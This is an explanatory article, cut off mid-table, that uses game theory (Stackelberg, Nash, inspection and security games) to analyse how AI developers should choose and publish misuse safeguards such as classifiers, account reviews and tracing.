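# Game-theoretic models of attackers and defenders in the choice of AI misuse safeguards

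## What do attacker–defender models of AI misuse describe?

An attacker–defender model of AI misuse uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, to work out what two parties will do. The defender is a developer, a company that offers an AI model to users and decides how to protect it. The attacker is a person or group that wants the model's help in doing harm. The developer wants to know what attackers will try before it spends money on protection, and attackers want to know what protection they will meet before they put effort into getting round it. What each side does can depend on how much one side knows about the other when it acts.

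### Misuse and the safeguards against it

Misuse is harm that a user intends, as opposed to harm from a model that malfunctions. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the International AI Safety Report, lists criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks and biological risks as misuse.

A misuse safeguard is any measure that makes such use harder or less rewarding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, catalogues about twenty measures against biological misuse alone. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer might run several together. Five kinds matter most for the games discussed here:

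- Refusal training. The developer trains the model itself to turn harmful requests down. A user asks how to obtain a dangerous pathogen, and the model declines.
- Input and output filters. Separate programs, called classifiers, check what goes into the model and what comes out. A classifier blocks a request for weapon-making instructions before the model sees it, and logs the incident.
- Account review and bans. The developer looks at what a user does over time. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues describe, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities.
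- Vetted access. The developer reserves some capabilities for people whose identity or institution it has checked. A verified virology laboratory gets answers that an anonymous account does not.
- Repair of flaws. Someone reports a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and the developer retrains the model and its filters to resist it. The hypothetical developer does this every 24 hours.

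In practice, developers combine these safeguards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth. A failure in one layer does less damage if other layers are in place. Most games reduce the layers to one or two choices, which is less realistic but makes it possible to see why a choice is good.

A list of safeguards does not show how attackers will respond to them. Unlike a hard disk failure, an attack becomes more likely at a point that has been left unguarded. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says that refusing malicious requests outright may lead attackers to vary their methods and make misuse less visible. A developer that counted only refused requests would miss this change.

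### Players, choices, payoffs and information

A modeller sets up a game by specifying the players, the choices open to each, the payoff each gets from every combination of choices, and what each knows when choosing. Here the players are the developer and the attacker. The developer might choose whether to run a filter, or what share of accounts to review. The attacker might choose whether to try at all, which method to use, or how long to spend. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player prefers an outcome. Only the order of these numbers matters when outcomes are certain, but their sizes also matter when chance is involved, because players then compare averages.

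The developer's payoff has three main parts: the harm from misuse, the cost of running the safeguard, and the loss from turning away honest users. If only the harm mattered, the developer would do best to refuse everybody, which would stop all misuse. The other two parts can be large enough to determine which safeguard it chooses. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited where the company could use them, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The newer system refuses 0.05% and needs less than a fortieth of the computing that an intermediate design required. Other safeguards burden honest users in ways that are harder to measure. Identity checks, for example, add friction, raise privacy concerns and can exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

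On the attacker's side, the models include the value of success, the effort required, and the risk of losing access or being identified. Clymer and colleagues measure effort mainly in time. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means more than two weeks spent trying to cause large-scale harm. They then ask how many such people would give up as the time needed grows. They also convert bans into time. Testers who play the attacker keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time. This is a convenient way to represent losing an account, but it seems less suitable for the risk of a police visit, which some attackers would consider far worse than any number of lost hours.

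### A game with four outcomes

The table below adapts an example that Conitzer (2016) uses to explain commitment in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. The labels are new, and the attacker's two payoffs in the bottom row are each 1 lower than in the original, which doesn't change any of the attacker's decisions. "Trace" means that after a harmful exchange, the developer identifies who was behind the account and reports them. Tracing happens too late to prevent the harm, so it can protect the developer only by deterring attackers.

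| | Attacker attempts | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does not trace | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Developer traces | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |

Each cell lists the developer's payoff first and the attacker's second. The developer's highest payoff is 3, in the top right cell, where nobody attacks and the developer does no tracing. An attempt lowers its payoff by 2 and tracing lowers it by 1, which gives its payoffs in the other three cells. The attacker gets 0 for staying away, 1 for an untraced attempt and −1 for an attempt that is reported to the police.

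Suppose first that neither side sees what the other chooses. If the attacker attempts, the developer gets 1 without tracing and 0 with it. If the attacker stays away, the developer gets 3 without tracing and 2 with it. Either way, not tracing is the developer's best response, the choice with the highest payoff given what the other side does. The attacker can work this out, and its best response to a developer that does not trace is to attempt, so both sides get 1. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

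In a simultaneous-move game, neither side knows the other's choice when it makes its own. Despite the name, the two sides can act at different times, and timing matters only if it lets one side learn what the other has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms planning marketing campaigns. One may settle its plan months before the other, but the game is still simultaneous if neither knows the other's plan when it decides. The same holds for a developer that installs a filter in January and an attacker who arrives in June knowing nothing about it.

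If the developer instead chooses first, commits to its choice, and shows it to the attacker, the model becomes a sequential-move game. This is also called a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it for competing firms in 1934. The developer is the leader because it commits, and the attacker is the follower because it responds. If the developer commits to not tracing, the attacker attempts and the developer gets 1. If it commits to tracing, the attacker stays away, because staying away gives the attacker 0 and attempting gives it −1, and the developer gets 2. The developer should therefore trace, which reverses its earlier best choice even though the payoffs in the table are the same.

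The developer can do better still with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. If it commits to tracing 51% of cases, an attempt is worth 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × (−1) = −0.02 to the attacker, slightly less than the 0 it gets by staying away. The attacker therefore stays away, and the developer gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, because it still deters the attacker but skips tracing in nearly half of cases. At exactly 50%, the attacker is indifferent. Theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower does what suits the leader, so the developer gets 2.5, the most it can get. The commitment to trace 50% of cases and the attacker's response of staying away form the Stackelberg equilibrium.

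These models assume an attacker who calculates well. In *CSC304 Lecture 7*, slides for a university course on game theory, Shah lists real-world uses of such games, including at Los Angeles airport and in wildlife patrols in Uganda, and notes that the poachers in the Uganda case are not fully rational. There is no obvious reason to expect someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot to be more rational, so it would be unwise to rely on a deterrent that works by a margin of 0.02.

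### The policy and the single case

The 51% figure is a policy, meaning a rule or set of probabilities that the developer could publish. The realised choice is what happens to a particular account. An attacker may know one without knowing the other, and this difference matters a good deal in the small game.

Suppose the developer randomly marks 51% of accounts for tracing at sign-up. An attacker who knows the percentage, but not whether their own account is marked, still stays away. An attacker who can find out goes ahead only if the account is unmarked. This lowers the developer's average payoff from 2.49 to 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 1 = 1.51, which is worse than the 2 it would get by tracing everyone. Conitzer points out that, in general, the leader gains nothing by randomising if the follower sees the outcome of the draw. In rock-paper-scissors, a player loses nothing by telling an opponent that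 she picks each shape a third of the time, but she loses every round if the opponent sees her choice before responding.

When a company reviews only some of its accounts, "the attacker knows the safeguard" can mean that the attacker knows what share of accounts the company reviews, or that the attacker knows which accounts it reviews. A company can publish the share without revealing which accounts it reviews.

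### Moving first, being seen and being committed

Calling a game "Stackelberg" implies that one player moves first, that the next player observes the move perfectly, and that the first player cannot go back on it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, set out to separate the first two assumptions. The tracing game shows what happens when one of these assumptions is missing.

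Suppose a developer moves first by signing a contract it cannot cancel with an outside investigator, but tells nobody. The attacker expects no tracing and so attempts misuse. The developer's payoff is 0, less than if it had never signed.

Suppose next that a developer tells attackers it will trace every harmful exchange but does not bind itself to do so. Once an attempt has taken place, the harm is done and tracing would only lower the developer's payoff by another 1, so it has a reason not to trace. An attacker who sees this ignores the announcement. Shah sums up the second player's answer to such an empty promise as "Yeah right." For a published safeguard to deter attackers, they have to believe that the developer will carry it out even when doing so is no longer in its interest. A filter that runs automatically on every request meets this condition more easily than a promise that staff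 will investigate.

A visible, binding commitment also helps less in some games than in others. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a leader that commits to its best mixed strategy does no better and no worse than under simultaneous play. The tracing game is not zero-sum, because if the developer is going to trace, both sides are better off when the attacker stays away. AI misuse in general is unlikely to be zero-sum either. When a filter refuses an honest user, the developer loses but the attacker gains nothing, and the developer doesn't gain the hours an attacker wastes.

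Several recent papers on AI make the defender the leader. In Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender commits to spending on finding and fixing flaws before the attacker decides how hard to search. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), an AI laboratory commits to a release policy, and both attackers and the people defending software then respond. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) describes security games in which the attacker observes the defender's strategy, which may be randomized, and then picks a target. Whether real attackers know that much is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the safeguard. Anyone can provoke a refusal by typing a request, but a user may not notice an account review until they are banned.

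The choice between the two kinds of model depends on whether visibility changes which safeguard is best or only how well it works. In the tracing game it changes which is best, since the developer should trace if attackers can see its choice and it is bound by that choice, but not if they can't see it. If a filter is so cheap and effective that the developer would run it whatever the attacker did, it is the right choice in either game. Visibility then affects only the result, which could be better or worse, since some attackers would see the filter and give up while others would study it for gaps.

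## How does the best safeguard depend on what the attacker sees first?

The best choice depends largely on whether a safeguard is worth using even when it fails to deter an attack. If it is, the developer will want some of it even if attackers can't see it, and making it visible mainly adds deterrence. If it isn't, the safeguard is worthwhile only if it deters attackers, and they must know about it to be deterred. The two small games below, one about reviewing accounts and one about filters, work through these cases with illustrative payoffs.

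### The account-review game

A developer can have staff read an account's history or leave the account alone. The person behind the account can make one harmful attempt or none. The developer's payoff again comes first in each cell.

| | Attacker attempts | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reviews | −3, −8 | −1, 0 |
| Developer does not review | −10, 2 | 0, 0 |

The developer loses 1 by reviewing an account, and an attempt on an unreviewed account does harm worth 10. On a reviewed account, staff stop most of the harm, but harm worth 2 occurs before they act, so the developer's total loss, including the review, is 3. The attacker gains 2 from an undetected attempt and loses 8 from one that leads to a ban and a police report.

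If the attacker knows these payoffs but cannot see what the developer does, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always reviewed, the attacker would stay away, and the reviews would be unnecessary. If the developer never reviewed, the attacker would attempt, and reviewing would be worthwhile because losing 3 is better than losing 10. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random. Each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its two options, since a player who preferred one option would always take it.

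Let *p* be the share of accounts that the developer reviews. An attempt is worth −8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 10*p* to the attacker, which equals the 0 from staying away when *p* = 0.2. Now let *q* be the probability of an attempt. The developer's expected loss is 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* from reviewing an account and 10*q* from leaving it alone. These are equal when *q* = 1/8. The developer therefore reviews 20% of accounts, the attacker attempts 12.5% of the time, and the developer's expected loss is 10 × 0.125 = 1.25. The 12.5% can describe one attacker who chooses at random, or a population in which one in eight of the people who might misuse the model does so.

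Next, suppose the developer publishes its review rate and commits to it, but users still cannot tell whether their own account is under review. At a published rate of 15%, an attempt is worth 0.5 to the attacker, so the attacker goes ahead and the developer loses 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 10 = 8.95. At 21%, an attempt is worth −0.1, so the attacker stays away and the developer loses only the cost of the reviews, 0.21. The best rate to commit to is just over 20%, with a loss of about 0.2.

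Publication hardly changes the review rate, but it removes the attempts and about five-sixths of the loss. In the unseen game, attackers cannot all stay away in equilibrium, because the developer would then stop reviewing and attackers, expecting that, would come back. A developer that has publicly committed to reviewing 20% of accounts does so even if no one attempts misuse, so the same rate deters everyone.

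The policy does change if users can see whether their own account is under review. Users under review stay away, and the developer loses 1 for each of them. The others attempt misuse, which loses the developer 10 each. If the developer reviews a share *p* of users, the expected loss per user is *p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 9*p*. This is 8.2 at a review rate of 20% and falls to its lowest value, 1, when the developer reviews everyone.

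A loss of 1 is still below the 1.25 of the unseen game, so here even complete visibility is better for the developer than complete secrecy. That result depends on the harm of 2 that gets through before staff act. If the developer learned something worth more than 2 from each attempt it caught, such as a new jailbreak to repair, its loss would be lower in the unseen game.

Penalties also work differently in the two versions. If the attacker sees nothing first, the equilibrium review rate depends only on the attacker's payoffs, and the attempt rate depends only on the developer's. Raising the attacker's loss on a reviewed account from 8 to 18 lowers the review rate to 10%, but attempts stay at 12.5% and the developer still loses 1.25. If the rate is published, the same change halves the developer's loss, from 0.2 to 0.1. Halving the cost of a review does help when the rate is secret, cutting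 attempts to 6.25% and the loss to 0.625. The secret-rate result about penalties assumes that attackers work out the developer's new review rate exactly. Real attackers who hear of a harsher penalty might be frightened into making fewer attempts, at least for a while.

### At exactly 20%

At a published rate of exactly 20%, the attacker gets 0 whether it makes an attempt or stays away, so its payoffs don't determine its choice. The developer loses 0.2 if the attacker stays away and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.6 if the attacker makes an attempt. The usual assumption is that ties are broken in favour of the leader, here the developer, so the attacker stays away.

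*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) traces how theorists came to justify this assumption. An early treatment in the 1960s made it without deriving it, and added that a leader who doubted it could commit to a slightly higher rate and do almost as well. Later work derived it from the concept of equilibrium. Suppose the attacker did attempt misuse at exactly 20%. The developer would then want to go slightly higher, but 20.1% is worse than 20.01%, which is worse than 20.001%, and so on. The developer would have no best choice, and an equilibrium requires one. So in the only equilibrium, the attacker stays away at 20%.

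This argument makes the mathematics tidy, but it gives no reason to think that a real attacker who was exactly indifferent would refrain from attacking. The developer also has little reason to set the rate exactly at the threshold, since it loses only 0.01 by going one percentage point too high and more than 8 by falling just short. It also has to guess the attacker's payoffs. If an uncaught attempt is worth 3 to the attacker rather than 2, the rate needed is 3/11, or about 27%, and a developer that published a rate of 21% would lose 8.53. A rate of 30% would deter anyone whose gain was below about 3.4, and the developer would lose 0.3, still only a quarter of its loss in the unseen game. With these numbers, it makes sense to set the rate well above the estimated threshold.

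### What inspection games add

The account-review game is an inspection game, a type of game that theorists have studied since the 1960s, first for arms control. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee is following a rule that the inspectee could gain by breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, and shows that the inspector fits naturally into the role of Stackelberg leader.

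Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, pointed out that the inspector can lead by announcing a random strategy in advance, but the other side cannot, because it has already promised to comply and cannot openly threaten to break its word. Users who have accepted terms of service that forbid misuse are in much the same position. An attacker would gain from leading if it could. If it could commit to attempting misuse slightly less than one time in eight, the developer would do better not to review, and the attacker's average payoff would be about 0.25 instead of 0. But it is hard to see how an anonymous attacker could make such a promise believable.

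Von Stengel gives a general solution for two-by-two games of this shape. The inspection rate to announce is the attacker's gain from an uninspected violation, divided by that gain plus the attacker's loss from an inspected one. In the account-review game this is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. This rate and the attacker's expected payoff, which is 0 here, are the same as in the simultaneous game. Announcing the rate therefore raises the developer's expected payoff by 1.05 without lowering the attacker's.

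Inspectees' behavior gives some support to the leadership version. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of the book *Compliance Quantified*, observes that in practice inspectees act legally in the vast majority of cases, which fits a game with no violations better than one in which an eighth of them cheat. This is weak evidence about AI misuse, though, because most chatbot users never wanted to do harm and would look just as compliant without reviews.

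In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspectee can count them as they happen. A developer with a small review team could face a similar problem. Suppose the team has time to review an account in only one of four weeks, and an attacker plans a single attempt from that account. The penalty is four times the gain, as in the account-review game. The solution is to hold the review in each of the first three weeks with probability 1/8 and in the last week with probability 5/8. If the developer commits to this, the attacker waits until the review has taken place and then attacks, because no more reviews will follow. The probability of an attack is therefore 3/8, the chance that the review takes place before the last week.

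Now suppose the attacker cannot tell when the review has taken place. The developer can pick one of the four weeks at random, with equal probability. An attempt in any week then has a 25% chance of coinciding with the review, above the 20% needed to deter the attacker, so the attacker makes no attempt all month. The staff time is the same in both cases. The attacker can safely know that there will be one review a month, but should not be able to see that this month's review is over. Von Stengel suggests a related extension for future models, where the parties agree on an overall frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number.

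### The filter game

The second game has the developer choosing between a light filter and a strict one.

| | Attacker attempts | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Light filter | −8, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Strict filter | −9, −1 | −3, 0 |

The developer loses an extra 3 by running the strict filter, through computing and honest users turned away. If the attacker makes an attempt, the strict filter reduces the harm from 8 to 6, so the developer loses 9 in total instead of 8. The filter also makes an attempt so laborious that the attacker ends up 1 worse off than if they had never tried.

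If the attacker cannot see the filter, the light one is better for the developer whether or not the attacker makes an attempt. The developer loses 8 instead of 9 if there is an attempt, and 0 instead of 3 if there isn't. The attacker can work this out and makes an attempt, since one against a light filter is worth 1, so the developer loses 8. Secretly mixing the two filters would be worse, because every use of the strict one adds to the loss.

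If the developer commits to one filter and the attacker sees which one, the light filter again leads to an attempt and a loss of 8. The strict filter deters the attacker and leaves a loss of 3. The developer should therefore choose the strict filter, even though it was the worse option against each of the attacker's choices. The same reversal occurred in the tracing game, where the harm was already done by the time tracing began. It occurs here even though a filter acts before the harm, because the loss from running the strict filter is greater than the harm it prevents.

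A published mixture does better still. *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) gives a general method for finding the best mixture. For each possible response by the follower, the method finds the leader's best commitment that would produce that response, and then compares the results. If the defender uses the strict filter with probability *s*, an attempt is worth (1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s* to the attacker.

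- To have the attacker attempt, *s* must be at most 0.5. The developer's loss is 8 + *s*, which is lowest at *s* = 0, where it is 8.
- To have the attacker stay away, *s* must be at least 0.5. The loss is 3*s*, which is lowest at *s* = 0.5, where it is 1.5.

The second option is better, so the developer should publish a half-and-half mixture and lose 1.5, given the usual assumption about ties. In larger games, each of these steps is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, show more generally that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy gets equilibrium payoffs at least as high as its Nash payoffs.

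A half-and-half filter is harder to arrange than a 20% review rate. The developer could randomly assign each account to one of the two filters, but a user might find out which by typing a few borderline requests. If attackers could always tell, half would stay away and half would attempt. The developer would lose 3 for each attacker who stayed away and 8 for each who attempted, an average of 5.5, compared with 3 if everyone got the strict filter. Even a slightly informative test could make an attempt worthwhile when the mixture is exactly half, because the attacker is already indifferent between attempting and staying away.

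The results of the two games are easier to compare side by side:

| What the attacker sees | Account review: best policy | Loss | Filter: best policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Review 20% | 1.25 | Light for everyone | 8 |
| The published probabilities | Review just over 20% | About 0.2 | Strict half the time | 1.5 |
| The realised choice | Review everyone | 1 | Strict for everyone | 3 |

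In both games, the developer uses the more burdensome safeguard most when attackers can see the realised choice. The games differ in the first two rows. Publishing the probabilities barely changes how often the developer reviews accounts, but it raises use of the strict filter from never to half the time. When faced with an actual attempt, the developer gains 7 by reviewing the account and loses 1 by using the strict filter, so it has a reason to review in secret but not to use the strict filter in secret.

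The two games also differ when the developer moves second. If staff in the account-review game could see an attempt before deciding whether to review, they would always review it. The attacker would expect this and not attempt, so the developer would lose nothing. In the filter game, a developer that saw the attempt first would still choose the light filter, and the attacker would still attempt. Better detection could therefore replace commitment in the account-review game, but not in the filter game.

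### What makes the commitment believable

A developer has the most reason to abandon either published policy when it is working. Once nobody attempts misuse, a developer that reviews a fifth of its accounts could save 0.2 per account by stopping, and one with the strict filter could save 3 by switching to the light one. Von Stengel similarly notes that inspectors who cannot commit to a policy would respond to good behaviour by not inspecting.

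If attackers expect the developer to give in to this temptation, publication has no effect and the losses return to 1.25 and 8. The damage is much greater in the filter game. An uncommitted developer still reviews a fifth of accounts because attempts make reviewing worthwhile, but it never uses the strict filter because attempts give it no reason to.

An outside audit is one way to bind the developer. Von Stengel describes the inspector using a "roulette wheel" or another random device whose probabilities the other side can verify. A developer could similarly draw its list of accounts at random and give an auditor a sealed copy before the month begins. Afterwards, the auditor checks that staff reviewed those accounts. Users learn that the 20% is real without learning who is on the list. The auditor would also have to check the quality of the reviews, since staff could meet the quota by glancing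 at each account for ten seconds and catch very little.

A law could penalise a developer for departing from its published policy. To deter this, the fine multiplied by the chance of being found out must exceed what the developer would save. If a regulator would discover one lapse in ten, the fine for dropping account reviews must be more than 0.2/0.1 = 2. The fine for replacing the strict filter with the light one must be more than 3/0.1 = 30, nearly four times what the developer loses from an attempt against the light filter. A developer can also reduce its temptation to drop reviews by buying a year of them in advance with no refund, since stopping would then save nothing.

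Reputation might be enough to keep the developer reviewing, without any outside body. Suppose attackers would notice a lapse after one month and never believe the developer again. If the developer stopped its reviews, it would gain 0.2 once and then lose an extra 1.05 every month, so stopping would be worthwhile only if it cared very little about the future.

When a review policy deters everyone, there are no attempts and so no bans, and outsiders can't tell whether the developer is still reviewing. A relaxed filter is easier to spot, because honest users and researchers would notice that requests the filter used to refuse now went through. Reputation therefore seems a more promising way to hold a developer to a strict filter than to a review rate, which probably needs an auditor.

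## When is the best safeguard the same whether or not it is observed?

Under several conditions, the policy that is best against attackers who know it is also best against attackers who don't. A developer can then skip the effort of working out whether attackers know its policy. "Observed" here means that attackers know the published probabilities but not which safeguard the developer chose. If they can also see the choice, the best policy often changes even when these conditions hold.

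### An attacker whose choice is fixed

The simplest case is when the attacker would do the same thing against every available safeguard. Publishing a policy helps the developer by changing what attackers do, so it can't help against this attacker. Suppose the attacker in the account-review game gains 20 from an undetected attempt and still gains 5 from a detected one, because most of the useful answers arrive before the ban. This attacker attempts misuse at any review rate. The developer loses 3 with a review and 10 without, so it reviews every account whether or not it publishes the rate.

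The condition has to hold for every safeguard the developer could choose, including ones it has never tried. For example, someone who is not deterred by bans might still give up if opening an account required a passport.

A safeguard that is the developer's best reply to everything the attacker might do is best in both games only if it also leads the attacker to do what the developer prefers. The light filter was always the best reply, but the developer still did better by committing to the strict one. Repairing a flaw that also crashes honest users' sessions might meet both conditions, since the repair is worthwhile even if nobody attacks, and it makes attacking less attractive.

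### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

Suppose a developer has one review team, which can look for either fraud or malware on a given day. The attacker makes one attempt, and the developer loses exactly what the attacker gains:

| | Attacker tries fraud | Attacker tries malware |
|---|---|---|
| Team reviews fraud | 0 | 10 |
| Team reviews malware | 6 | 0 |

Suppose the developer publishes *p*, the share of days that the team spends on fraud. A fraud attempt is worth 6(1 − *p*) to the attacker, and a malware attempt is worth 10*p*. The attacker will choose whichever is worth more, so the developer minimizes the larger value by setting the two equal, which gives *p* = 0.375. The team spends 37.5% of its days on fraud and 62.5% on malware, and the expected loss is 3.75.

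If the split is secret, the attacker can try fraud with probability 62.5% and malware with probability 37.5%. This yields an average of 0.375 × 10 = 3.75 if the team is reviewing fraud and 0.625 × 6 = 3.75 if it is reviewing malware. The attacker can therefore get 3.75 without knowing anything about the team's plans, and the developer's split stops it from getting more. So the split is the developer's Nash strategy as well as its Stackelberg strategy, and the loss is 3.75 in both games. The attacker tries fraud, the less valuable kind of misuse, more often because the team guards it less.

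In every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices, the best safeguard is the same whether or not it is observed, as long as both sides may randomise. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) recounts that von Neumann and Morgenstern later explained the idea through two imaginary games, in each of which one side picks its probabilities first and the other replies knowing the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. In a zero-sum game, it makes no difference which side goes first.

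The result depends on attackers not knowing which kind of misuse the team is reviewing that day. If they know, they will try the other kind, and the developer will lose an average of 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 6 = 7.5 with the 37.5/62.5 split. It would lose only 6 by reviewing malware every day.

*On the commitment value* proves that the equivalence extends slightly beyond zero-sum games, to games in which a player who gains by changing its own choice never makes the other player better off too. But when deterrence succeeds, the attacker gains by holding back and the defender also benefits, as in the tracing game. A developer that hopes to deter people as well as catch them therefore needs some other reason to think that visibility won't change its policy.

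### Why publishing probabilities never does worse

Von Stengel and Zamir showed that in all two-player games of this kind, zero-sum or not, a leader who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. A developer can always publish the probabilities it would have used in the Nash equilibrium. The attacker's equilibrium choice is still a best response to them, so the developer gets at least its Nash payoff if the attacker breaks ties in the developer's favor. Publishing different probabilities may give the developer a higher payoff. The result therefore guarantees a minimum payoff, but not that the best policy is the same whether or not the attacker observes it.

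The guarantee fails if the developer can only commit to a definite choice. In the fraud and malware game, the Nash strategy is a mixture, so a developer that has to publish a definite rule can't use it. The best definite rule is to review malware every day, which loses 6, compared with 3.75 for the mixture. The developer would therefore do better to randomise without publishing a rule.

Companies may also publish a partial commitment, such as a promise to review between 10% and 30% of accounts. *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, an economics discussion paper, analyses leaders who can commit only to certain sets of actions. If the sets are separate ranges that together cover all the options, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs in the simultaneous game and under full commitment. With other kinds of sets, the leader can end up below its worst payoff in the simultaneous game, so a vague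 commitment can be worse than none.

Suppose the attacker has a single best response to each definite choice of safeguard. *On the commitment value* also shows that if the developer's best commitment is a definite choice, even with mixtures allowed, that choice is part of a Nash equilibrium. Because the attacker strictly prefers its response, the developer could mix in a tiny amount of another safeguard without changing what the attacker does. If this helped the developer, the definite choice would not have been the best commitment, so it must already be a best reply to what the attacker is doing. In such games, publishing the policy can beat simultaneous play only when the published policy is random, as it was in the tracing, account-review and filter games.

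### Security games

The designers of patrol schedules for Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals assumed that attackers would watch before striking. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) ask whether those schedules would still be right if attackers didn't watch.

In a security game, the defender has a fixed number of resources, such as patrols, to protect a list of targets. The attacker picks one target. Each side's payoff depends only on which target the attacker picks and whether a resource covers it. Covering the attacked target makes the defender better off and the attacker worse off. The two sides may value the targets differently, so the game need not be zero-sum.

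The review team fits this model. Suppose the developer now loses 30 when the team misses fraud and still loses 10 when it misses malware, while the attacker's gains remain 6 and 10. The best split of the team between fraud and malware doesn't change, even though missed fraud now does the developer more harm.

If the developer publishes a fraud share below 37.5%, the attacker tries fraud and the developer loses more than 18.75. Above 37.5%, the attacker tries malware and the developer loses 10*p*, which is lowest just above the threshold, at about 3.75. If the split is secret, the team must still spend 37.5% of its days on fraud, because at any other share the attacker would always choose the same kind of misuse and the team would want to move more of its days to that kind. The attacker then tries fraud 25% of the time, and the developer loses 7.5, about twice as much as when it publishes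 nearly the same split.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove two general results behind this example. First, in any security game, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly its minimax strategies, which minimize the attacker's best available payoff. How the defender values the targets affects how often the attacker strikes each one, but not how the defender should spread its cover in a Nash equilibrium. Second, every Stackelberg strategy is also a minimax strategy, and therefore a Nash strategy, if a resource that can cover a group of targets together can also cover any part of that group alone. They call such a group a schedule, and the condition "subsets of schedules are schedules".

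The proof is by contradiction and starts by assuming that some Stackelberg strategy leaves the attacker with more than the minimum payoff. The defender could then increase cover on all the targets that tempt the attacker most, by amounts that keep them equally tempting. The attacker would still choose among the same targets, but each would be better covered, so the defender would gain and the original strategy can't have been the best one to publish. The defender finds the right amounts of cover by starting from a minimax strategy and trimming it where there is too much. This is possible only if the defender can assign a resource to some of the targets it could cover and leave out the rest.

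Suppose each resource can cover any single target, and *v* is the lowest value to which the defender can hold the attacker's best payoff. The cover on a target is then (the attacker's payoff there without cover − *v*) divided by the amount by which cover lowers that payoff. For fraud this is (6 − 3.75)/6, or 37.5%. A third kind of misuse worth 3 to the attacker would get no review, however much harm it did and whether or not the review rates were published, because the attacker already expects 3.75 elsewhere. This conclusion is sound for one attacker whose payoffs the developer knows, but it is risky to rely on if another attacker wants the third kind of misuse for its own sake.

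Korzhyk and colleagues also model a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching and assigns a probability to that possibility. A strategy that is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy remains an equilibrium choice whatever the probability is, so the defender doesn't need to estimate it.

### When cover comes in bundles

A four-target example from the same paper shows that the condition on schedules matters. One patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and can't cover only one target in a pair.

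| Target | Defender's payoff: covered, uncovered | Attacker's payoff: covered, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | −2, −3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The attacker always does better at target 1 or 2 than at target 3 or 4. If the attacker can't see the patrol plan, the defender has no reason to send the patrol to 3 and 4, so it always covers 1 and 2. The attacker then gets 2 from target 1 and 3 from target 2, so it chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

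If the defender can publish its plan, it sends the patrol to each pair half the time. Targets 1 and 2 are then both worth 3.5 to the attacker. If the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, it attacks target 1 and the defender gets 9.5. The defender sends half its patrols to targets that nobody will attack so that target 1 stays attractive. If the patrol could cover target 2 alone, the defender would always cover target 2 and add target 1 two-thirds of the time, which is also a Nash strategy.

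Review staff can usually skip one kind of account during a shift. A single classifier that screens several topics may be harder to switch off for just one. Air marshals have a similar difficulty protecting only one leg of a trip, since they fly out and back. They could in principle travel as ordinary passengers on the other leg, but attackers would have to believe that they would not intervene in a hijacking.

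Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings and checked whether the Stackelberg strategy was also a Nash strategy. With one attack and patrols that covered single targets, it always was, as the theorem requires. With patrols that covered bundles of two or three targets, it failed to be one in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of available bundles grew. The payoffs were whole numbers drawn at random from −10 to 10, so these percentages are weak evidence about any particular airport or AI company. Still, bundling seems to be a much smaller problem than multiple attacks, since allowing the attacker two or three strikes produced failures in many games across a wide range of settings.

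### Attackers who strike more than once

The next table relabels one of the paper's examples as a case of AI misuse. The developer has one review team, which can cover only one kind of misuse at a time. A review of pathogen advice comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

| Kind of misuse | Developer's loss: reviewed, unreviewed | Attacker's gain: reviewed, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen advice | 10, 11 | 1, 3 |
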